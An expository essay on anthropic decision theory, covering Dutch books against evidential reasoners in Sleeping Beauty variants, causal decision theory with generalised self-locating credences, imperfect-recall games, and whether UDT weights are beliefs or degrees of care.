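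Before the experiment, the bookie sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her another that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin landed "opposite". If the coin lands "grey", she pays 44 and gets back 42. If it lands "opposite", she pays 68 and gets back 66, so she loses 2 either way.

The first bet has an expected gain of 1, so everyone accepts it. A causal reasoner values the payout of the second at 2/3 × 33 = 22 and refuses to pay 24. An evidential reasoner in a white room reasons that she would do the same in a black one, since nothing distinguishes them except their colour. On "opposite" she therefore expects to win 9 twice, and the bet is worth

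2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

She accepts, as she would in a black room. Her mistake is to count her black-room bets only in the worlds that are still possible after seeing white, which leaves out the one world where betting in a black room loses money. Before the experiment, a policy of accepting in both rooms had an expected value of 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3. An updateless agent would also treat the two rooms as a single choice, but would include the ruled-out world in the sum and refuse.

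Conitzer thinks it would be unreasonable for an evidential reasoner to deny that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. If we see someone treat a person on her left kindly, we expect her to be kind to people on her right. Beauty might even know from a brain scan that the colour of the room doesn't affect how she decides.

She could instead change her credences by leaving grey wakings out of her reference class. When she sees white, her credence in "grey" would then be 1/2, because the white waking would be the only one in its world that counts. The second bet would be worth −3 again, so she would refuse it. This works because the class contains exactly the wakings that share her decision. But Conitzer objects that leaving out grey rooms is hard to justify except by pointing to where the bookie offers his bets, and that her credence about the coin shouldn't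 depend on that.

The example doesn't need amnesia. Two people who think alike, share a bank account and can't talk to each other could take the white and black wakings and make the same losing bets without forgetting anything. The argument doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, in which a choice is evidence about a predictor rather than about a similar decision, so an evidential decision theorist might try to limit her theory to cases like Newcomb's.

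### Could you be the prediction?

Causal reasoners avoid Conitzer's Dutch book but still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate whether different self-locating beliefs could change that. The predictor might work by simulating you, in which case you could be the simulation. Suppose you give this a credence of 1/2. In the simulation, leaving the $1,000 causes the predictor to put in the million. In reality it costs you $1,000. Taking only the opaque box is then better by

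1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The same model covers a less accurate predictor. One that is right 75 per cent of the time could be tossing a coin, simulating you on tails and filling the box at random on heads. You then choose once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4. Either credence is high enough for a causal reasoner to leave the $1,000.

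The general problem allows any number of "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor, a twin or an exact copy. A dependence function gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. The best policy in advance (the ex ante optimal policy) has the highest expected value given this dependence. This standard is already evidential. If the predictor worked from the agent's genes, a causal reasoner who made a commitment as an adult would still plan to take both boxes, because the commitment could not affect the prediction.

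If every dependant is an exact copy, the earlier result applies. Cooper and colleagues restate a 2022 theorem by Oesterheld and Conitzer that a policy is stable for a causal reasoner who weights situations by expected visits exactly when no small shift towards any action has a positive first-order effect on the value judged in advance. Extending this to dependants that aren't copies is difficult.

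### Dorothea and Theodora

Cooper and colleagues use twins who have robbed a bank and must each decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, with amnesia in between, and counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea silent | 3 | 0 |
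| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Whatever Theodora does, Dorothea gains 2 by testifying. But the twins think alike. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to stay silent at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her at each waking, then doing what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. This reproduces F exactly. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives a credence of 1/7 to being herself. Staying silent then has a causal advantage of

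6/7 × 4F(p) × p(1 − p) − 1/7 × 2.

The first part is her possible influence as a simulation. She can change the majority only if the other two simulations disagree, and changing it helps only if Theodora also stays silent at the other waking. The second part is what she loses if she is the real Dorothea. The two parts are equal under the policy that is best in advance, p ≈ 0.88, so that policy is stable.

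An exact model of this kind is possible only if the probability of each of the dependant's actions can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, with no negative coefficients. Suppose the agent stays silent with probability p and a twin stays silent with probability 4p(1 − p). When p = 0, the twin is certain to testify, so she must testify whenever all her simulations do. When p = 1/2, she is supposed to be certain to stay silent, but any finite number of simulations might all testify by chance, and she would then testify too.

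In a second version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora's probability of silence at each waking is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. A square root isn't a polynomial, but simulations can approximate it. Theodora might run N simulations at each waking, find the fraction that stay silent and apply the square-root formula to that fraction. For any continuous dependence function, the approximation can be made as accurate as you like by increasing N. The approximate problems then have stable policies that approach the best policies in the real problem as N grows. For Dorothea, staying silent for certain is best in advance, and it is the only stable policy once N is large enough.

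This is weaker than an exact model, because a strange series of approximations can make other policies look stable too. An approximation can stay very close to the true curve but have many tiny waves, and each crest or trough may create a new stable policy. The best policies differ from these in that every series of good approximations has stable policies approaching them.

### Beliefs without simulations

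A causal reasoner only needs to compare small departures from the policy she expects to follow, so a model only needs to be accurate near that policy. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the simulations vary with the policy. Such a local model exists wherever the dependence function is differentiable, which roughly means that it looks like a straight line up close.

They then drop the simulations and define generalised generalised thirding (GGT). For each dependant, Dorothea uses a weight ρ and a rule τ that translates her actions into the dependant's. Suppose she moves her policy a tiny fraction ε of the way towards an action a. The weight and the rule have to satisfy

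F(new policy) ≈ F(old policy) + ερ × [τ(a) − F(old policy)].

So the dependant's policy moves a fraction ερ of the way towards τ(a). Dorothea's credence that she is in a given situation is proportional to

ρ × expected number of visits.

If she is in Theodora's situation and takes action a, she assumes Theodora's action is drawn from τ(a). For an exact copy, ρ can be 1 and τ can leave the action unchanged, which gives ordinary weighting by expected visits.

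In the version with the drug, one suitable choice is ρ = 0.8 for the drugged Dorothea and ρ = 2 for Theodora. Dorothea acts once and Theodora twice, so Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 4) = 1/6. Staying silent costs her 2 if she is. If she is Theodora, it raises the probability of silence at both wakings by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. The advantage of silence is

5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6,

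so staying silent for certain is stable.

The main theorem covers every problem with differentiable dependence functions. A policy is stable for a causal reasoner with GGT beliefs if and only if no small shift towards any action increases the policy's ex ante value to first order. Every ex ante optimal policy is therefore stable.

The theorem doesn't single out one set of credences, because infinitely many weights work. In a local model with one simulation per waking, Dorothea's credence that she is herself is 1/3 instead of 1/6. With N simulations per waking, it is 1/(2N + 1). All of these credences lead her to stay silent if N is large enough, so her choice can't show which one is correct.

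Her beliefs may also conflict with what she sees. Suppose twins in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma wear different shoes, one red and the other blue, and one twin sees that hers are red. To cooperate for causal reasons, she needs some credence that her choice is really that of her twin in blue shoes. Cooper and colleagues allow this deliberately. Every earlier rule in this debate assigned credence only to situations that match one's evidence, so a causal reasoner who relies on their result must give up that restriction as well as her preference for SSA or SIA.

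### Poisoned wine

The theorem can fail if the dependence function jumps. Suppose a predictor gives you a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if there was any chance that you would drink it. Drinking unpoisoned wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0. The best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow that policy, you can be sure the wine is safe, so a causal reasoner would rather drink it.

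Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable self-locating beliefs can make the best policy stable here. They require reasonable beliefs to meet two conditions. If an exact copy of you might exist, you must have some credence that you are that copy and that your choice influences what it does. And you can't give any credence to a situation that has no chance of arising under your policy. The second condition rules out worrying that the wine is poisoned when your policy guarantees that it isn't.

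The results also depend on people randomising independently. In another example, you can pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. A predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box the simulation didn't choose, or in a random box if the simulation declined. If you and the simulation toss separate coins, choosing a box at random wins half the time and gains 50 cents on average. If your random choice always matches the simulation's, any box you take is empty, so you should decline. But a causal reasoner who expects to decline thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, and pays for one.

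### Stable policies and chosen policies

Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that a causal reasoner who already expects to follow the best policy has no reason to leave it. The same may be true of a worse policy. The first version of the twins' problem has three stable policies.

| Probability that Dorothea stays silent | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

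The middle policy is the worst available, but the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Dorothea is unlikely to stay there, since any change in her expectations would give her a reason to move further away. The first policy is a bigger problem. If she expects to testify, so do all her simulations, and one dissenter can't change the majority. Testifying then looks better, as it does whenever she expects to stay silent with a probability below about 0.36.

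People with different information can get stuck on a worse policy in a similar way. In Dai's case of the two numbered copies, the policy that earns $20 in total is stable. But if both copies expect to choose at random, neither can do better by changing what she does with her own number, and they earn only $10 on average.

The driver doesn't face this problem, because he has only one stable policy, which is to continue two times out of three. But his calculation gives him no reason to follow it, since continuing, exiting and every mixture of the two are worth 8/5 to him. By his own reckoning he would do no worse by exiting, although a driver who always exited would get 0. Stability explains why he has no reason to abandon the plan once he has it, but he had to work out the plan beforehand, in the bar.

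Someone could list all the stable policies and choose the one with the highest value in advance. That would solve Dorothea's problem, but it relies on the same comparison that an updateless agent makes, and the self-locating credences would no longer determine the choice.

Finding the best policy can also be hard. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) reviews results on games in which players forget. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own policy. Computing a Nash equilibrium for these games is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for every large game. Teams face the same difficulty, because bridge partners who can't see each other's cards resemble one player who knows one hand at a time and forgets the other.

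*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) points out that some games of this kind have no Nash equilibrium. Causal stability is easier to guarantee. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to several players and proves that every finite game has at least one equilibrium of the kind it defines. *Imperfect-Recall Games* contains a similar result for causal decision theory.

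This makes causal reasoning useful to algorithm designers, even if they reject it as a theory of rational choice. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) adapts a family of learning methods to problems with any kind of forgetting. When a decision-maker, like the driver, may face the same situation twice without knowing it, the adapted methods use causal decision theory with compatible self-locating beliefs.

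## Are the weights beliefs about where one is, or degrees of care?

Two people can agree on the price of every coupon in Sleeping Beauty and still disagree about what the weights behind the price are. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai describes four views that he had held or considered. He applies them to possible worlds, but they carry over to observer-moments:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
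- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. People call this quantity "measure" or "reality fluid".
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each.

Dai finds something arbitrary in all four views. On the first, it is arbitrary which world is real, and we are very lucky to be alive, since most possible worlds are lifeless. On the second, someone who has observed nothing has no reason to expect one world rather than another, yet her weights can't all be equal. On the third, nobody knows what process distributes the reality fluid. The starting weights ought to express total ignorance, but a universal distribution already contains information, because anyone who examines it can infer which universal machine it uses. Dai doesn't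 think we can solve this by appealing to information that evolution gave us before we observed anything. We can trust that information only if evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, and then evolution needed a prior too.

The fourth view is just as arbitrary, but people may have arbitrary values. Dai leaned towards it for this reason, though he noted that it might only add another hard problem to those we already call "values". According to *what does probability really mean* (2022), many people seem to prefer this view.

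In 2011 Dai asked Christiano whether his weights measured how much each observer-moment exists or how much he cared about it. Dai was undecided. He usually used "UDASSA" for the first view, and he suggested calling the second updateless decision theory with a "universal measure of care". Such a measure needn't match the universal distribution exactly, because if human values are complicated, our concern for one another need not follow the simplest possible formula. Someone could start from program length and still refuse to care more about people on thick computers.

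### What would a disagreement be about?

Suppose Ann gives 64 times as much weight to the person in Room 1 as to the person in Room 10, while Ben weights them equally. If the weights measure how much each person exists, at least one of them has the facts wrong, even if no observation could show which. If the weights are credences, at least one of them may be reasoning badly. But if the weights are degrees of care, Ann and Ben may agree on every fact and differ only in their values, as people do when they disagree about how much they owe to strangers.

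One of Dai's readers complained that a creationist and an atheist would then differ only in taste. Dai accepted that the starting weights would have to come from moral philosophy, as the utility function already does. But he denied that thinking something makes it so. Once someone has her weights, there is a fact about which choices are best by those weights, and she can get it wrong.

The reader then asked why he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai replied that the reader presumably cared about other worlds too, and proposed a test. If somebody gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would you put all your money into lottery tickets, because you win in infinitely many worlds? If you would carry on much as before, you may already care more about simple worlds. The reader agreed this was a good point, but still thought there was a question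 about what he would actually experience. When he was younger he had tried wishing for things, and it hadn't worked.

The test shows that someone who treats the weights as degrees of care can behave normally. It isn't evidence that she is right to treat them that way, because someone who thinks simple worlds are more probable would also keep her money.

Another reader pointed out that seeing a coin land tails makes you almost certain of tails, but an altruist might still care about people in worlds where it landed heads. The reader suggested that a probability combines how much you care about a world with how much you think you can influence it. After seeing tails, you can usually ignore the heads worlds because nothing you do will affect them. Dai therefore regards ordinary updating as an approximation to UDT that works in most situations. Counterfactual mugging is an exception, because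 Omega makes your winnings on heads depend on what you would do after tails.

### Beauty bets with chocolate

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, argues that values affect even the odds that look most like beliefs. He tries to define a person's probability by the bets she would accept, and finds that the result depends on the prize. Suppose that at each waking Beauty chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate if a random number generator produces a number below p. Her probability for heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent.

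If eating two chocolates and forgetting both is twice as good as eating one and forgetting it, the answer is 1/3. But she might think that having exactly the same forgotten experience twice is no better than having it once. On tails, the generator then gives her two chances at a single worthwhile experience, so she is indifferent when

1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × [1 − (1 − p)²].

The solution is about 0.382. If she thinks the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first, her answer falls between 0.333 and 0.382.

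Matolcsi concludes that people should stop asking for probabilities in such cases and ask what decision someone faces. Another of his examples suggests a more cautious conclusion. Ten dollars would buy very little during hyperinflation, so the odds you would accept on a dollar bet that it will happen don't match how likely you think it is. Nobody infers that hyperinflation has no probability. Likewise, someone who thinks Beauty has a real credence in heads can say that bets paid in chocolate misrepresent it. Matolcsi tries a better currency, a happy planet that appears somewhere far away, which brings Beauty's answer back to 1/3. But this doesn't work for whether you live in a simulation, because you would need to know whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation.

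### A finite total in an infinite universe

Some people want a measure for comparing how good infinite worlds are, not for predicting where they are. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, helping one more person doesn't change either number. Matolcsi imagines an endless grid of houses, each with three happy people and one unhappy person, and a second grid with the proportions reversed. The first seems better, but you could turn it into the second just by moving people between houses, because both contain infinitely many people of each kind.

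A measure that sums to one avoids infinite totals. If w(s) is the weight of observer-moment s and U(s) is how good it is, the total value is

V = Σ w(s) × U(s).

If no moment is better than b or worse than −b, then V lies between −b and b, however many moments there are. Christiano thinks that for someone who uses UDT, the proper job of UDASSA, or of any theory of self-location, is to help define the utility function in this way. A commenter on Carlsmith's *on infinite ethics* (2022) similarly proposed adding up the simplicity of good and bad experiences instead of counting them.

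The limit b is essential. When a reader pointed out that moments might be arbitrarily blissful, Christiano agreed that the total would again have no limit. For example, if the nth moment has weight 2⁻ⁿ and value 2ⁿ, each moment adds 1 and the sum is infinite. An agent that values the number of paperclips in the universe has the same problem. To avoid it, the agent would have to add up the measure of the paperclips instead.

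When the limit holds, it also protects people from Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use magic powers to create an unimaginable number of happy people. With equal weights, he can always name a number large enough to outweigh your doubts. But if you and everyone in a situation like yours have a billionth of the total measure, the people he promises can have at most a billion times as much, whatever number he names. Matolcsi uses this reasoning to refuse the stranger's request.

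A finite total doesn't make the reshuffling problem go away. Take the infinite row of numbered rooms, with the weights from the earlier code. Three out of every four people are happy, with a value of 1, and the rest are unhappy, with a value of −1. If the unhappy people are in rooms 4, 8, 12 and so on, the total is

15/16 − 1/16 = 7/8.

If they are in rooms 1, 5, 9 and so on, it is

7/16 − 9/16 = −1/8.

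So someone who uses these weights must think that moving people between rooms can turn a very good world into a bad one, even though nobody's life gets worse.

### Obelisks and printed worlds

The formula for V gives a finite total whether w(s) measures existence or care. Matolcsi prefers care, partly because nobody could detect differences in existence. If the far side of your room contained very little reality fluid, you wouldn't notice any difference when you walked there. Your present moment might be some evidence of where the fluid is, but it is a single data point.

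He also describes what people could do if short programs made things more real. A civilisation could build the largest golden obelisk in the universe, so that a program could find its people by looking for the obelisk. If this shortened their locators by 60 bits, their weight would be multiplied by about 10¹⁸. Other civilisations would want to build larger obelisks, and eventually everyone might spend all their resources on the race. Mathematicians could also write a program for an ideal world, add uploaded copies of their own minds and print the text all over the galaxy. The ideal world would then have a short description ("the most common text in this universe"), and so a good deal of reality, although nobody had ever run the program.

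If the weights are degrees of care, you can decide not to care more about people who live beside obelisks. This is convenient, but it weakens the argument for using program length at all. Matolcsi doesn't feel that simple worlds matter so much more than complicated ones. He says he could just as well rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give the most dramatic a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. These weights would also give a finite total, so the problem of infinite value is a reason to adopt some measure, but not the universal one in particular.

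### Is it fair to care less about Room 100?

Carlsmith agrees that treating the weights as care makes them less mysterious, since people can care about whatever they like. But he objects on ethical grounds. The people in the rooms are equally real and can suffer equally, so caring less about some of them because it takes a longer program to locate them looks like prejudice. He compares it to giving more weight to people with blond hair or green hats.

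In his example, you give the person in Room 1 a sweet instead of saving the arm of the person in Room 100. With the code from earlier, Room 100 has 1/4,096 of Room 1's weight, so you should save the arm only if losing it is more than 4,096 times as bad as missing a sweet, which it probably is. But if the injured person were in Room 1,000,000, losing the arm would have to be about 275 billion times as bad. The weights are no more attractive when applied to your own future. You might agree in advance to care less about yourself if you turned out to be in Room 100, but feel differently once you were there and about to lose an arm.

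Defenders can repeat that equal weights are impossible for infinitely many people. If the weights are degrees of care, defenders can also choose to give the first 17 trillion rooms equal weight and let the weights fall only after that. Someone who takes the universal distribution as a guide to what exists can't do this, because she has to accept the higher weight that Room 1 gets from its short program. The equal weights bring back the Presumptuous Philosopher's trillion-fold preference, but as the view that helping a trillion people is a trillion times as important as helping one, which many people already hold. Anyone beyond the first 17 trillion rooms could still complain of discrimination.

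### What would repeated copying show?

Someone who goes through many copying experiments will remember a series of results. One critic of Dai's approach argued that these results must have definite frequencies, as coin tosses do, and that our values can't determine those frequencies. He wanted to know whether the frequencies would depend on the thickness of the silicon in our computers, for instance, or only on the algorithms they run. Dai didn't see what the experiment would reveal, because an outside observer can already work out which copies will remember which frequencies.

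Suppose a machine, starting with one person, copies everyone present in each of ten rounds, and after each round tells each person whether she was the original or the copy. At the end there are 1,024 people, one for every possible sequence of ten results. With equal weights, 66 per cent of the total weight belongs to people who were the original four, five or six times. If the original instead gets 90 per cent of the weight in each round, 93 per cent of the total belongs to the 56 people who were the original at least eight times. The same 1,024 people exist with the same memories in both cases, so a survey of them wouldn't show which weights are correct.

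The critic replied that in the many-worlds interpretation, a coin toss also splits observers, and some of them see very unusual sequences. Yet we see roughly half heads, and it would be odd to attribute this to our values. This is a serious difficulty for the care view. Its defenders can say that people with ordinary memories have most of the weight, but on their view this means only that we care more about such people, which may not help someone who wonders why her own memories are ordinary.

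Dai tried to show that remembered frequencies are a poor guide to action. In his example, an experimenter starts each round with a person called A and makes two copies, B and C. All three guess "A" or "not A" before they learn which one they are. The experimenter then makes a new copy of each person who guessed correctly, gives the new copy a cake, and deletes everyone but A. The survivor remembers having been A in 100 per cent of rounds, but guessing "not A" produces two cakes a round and guessing "A" produces only one. The critic thought that deleting people was cheating. If you count everyone who learns a label, A comes up a third of the time, which favours guessing "not A". But he had to decide whom to count to get this frequency, and he admitted that his way of counting might be wrong.

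### An updateless agent that seems to learn

*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) presents a game in which an updateless agent responds to copying much as the critic would want. In each round, an event with odds of 1 to N may occur. If it does, there will be N² copies of you. Otherwise there will still be one. Beforehand, you choose whether each resulting person gets a dollar if the event happens or a dollar if it doesn't. Everyone keeps their memories and plays the next round.

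With N = 10, SSA gives odds of 10 to 1 against copying, while SIA multiplies the odds of copying by 100 and gives 10 to 1 in favour. If you were sure of SSA but kept finding that the event had happened, you might begin to doubt SSA, as you would doubt that a coin was fair if it kept landing heads.

We can see how an ordinary reasoner would handle such doubts by replacing the copying with a random process. A hidden coin decides at the start whether SSA's odds or SIA's will apply throughout the game, and a random number generator then picks your result in each round. Each "copying" result favours SIA by 10 to 1, and each "no copying" result favours SSA by 10 to 1. After five rounds with copying and three without, the odds favour SIA by 100 to 1, so you should bet on copying.

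Now consider an updateless agent facing real copying. She values a dollar that goes to any future person at the average of that person's SSA weight and SIA weight. She chooses her whole policy at the start, and her values never change. People who remember a particular sequence of five rounds with copying and three without have SIA and SSA weights in the ratio 10⁵ to 10³. For them, the two bets have relative values of

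copying: 10⁵ × 10 + 10³ × 1 = 1,001,000

no copying: 10⁵ × 1 + 10³ × 10 = 110,000.

The best policy therefore has them bet on copying, with the same preference of 9.1 to 1 that updating would have produced.

| Rounds with copying | Rounds without copying | SIA weight to SSA weight | Next bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100 to 1 | Copying |
| 4 | 4 | 1 to 1 | Either |
| 3 | 5 | 1 to 100 | No copying |

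She hasn't updated. People who remember a lot of copying know that their choices mostly affect people whose weight comes from SIA, so they act as if SIA were true. Likewise, those who remember little copying act as if SSA were true. If many people played, most of the players at the end would favour SIA, because copying produces so many of them. But for most of the original players, the majority of their descendants would favour SSA.

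The agent can only learn to favour a rule that her values already include. If she starts with SSA weights alone, no amount of copying will move her towards SIA. If she starts at 99 to 1 in favour of SSA, it takes two more rounds with copying than without to change her bet. One reader thought that you would remain the person with your original body. The agent can include that view by giving each of the three rules a third of the starting weight. The people with the original body would then find that their experience supported this view.

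A commenter objected that with the right values, you could imitate any rule for updating, including an irrational one. Suppose ten coin tosses determine when copies of you appear. You could value money for your copies after heads, tails, heads, but value it much less after the fourth toss, whichever way it lands. You would then bet as if you expected every result of the fourth toss to lower your credence in how the first three landed. A Bayesian can't expect this, because her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have next, weighted by how likely each is.

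Sleeping Beauty can try a version of the game without any copying technology. If the odds against tails are 10 to 1 and tails leads to 100 times as many wakings, learning the result gives her ten-to-one evidence for one rule or the other. She has this evidence only until the experiment ends. A friend who joined her would update the same way. Past events that changed the size of the human population might also count as evidence, but nobody has identified one that would decide between the rules. Even if someone did, how much you should update would depend on the weights you started with.

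### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai was no longer confident that differences over self-location are really differences in values. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that this idea "seems to sidestep the problem". He asks whether it is true and, if so, where the values come from. He also isn't sure UDT is on the right track.

Another problem on Dai's list concerns indexical values, which refer to oneself, such as wanting one's own pain to stop. Suppose a machine is about to copy you, and afterwards copy 1 can give up $1 so that copy 2 gets $3. If you now care equally about both copies, you want copy 1 to accept, since together they gain $2. But if copy 1 cares only about herself and knows which copy she is, she will want to refuse, so you would prefer to change her values before she exists. Dai's utility function for UDT avoids this conflict because it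 ranks whole histories without reference to "me". People do seem to have indexical values, though, and he doesn't know what they should do about them.

In later comments, Dai says he uses UDT to make decisions and UDASSA to think about what to expect unconditionally, before taking into account what he sees now. He remains confused about what to expect next, given his present experience. UDT lets him ignore the question of where he is, which seems to work but doesn't explain why he finds himself here and now. UDASSA offers an explanation, but he doesn't use its weights to make decisions.

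Someone suggested closing this gap by deriving expectations from the stakes, so that you should expect to find yourself where money can do the most good. Dai objected that your expectations would then depend on what you were betting with, since money and other stakes may matter most in different places. It would also be unclear what to expect when you were just thinking about philosophy, with no bet to make. His two theories can still give different answers, as in his game with the ten-sided die.
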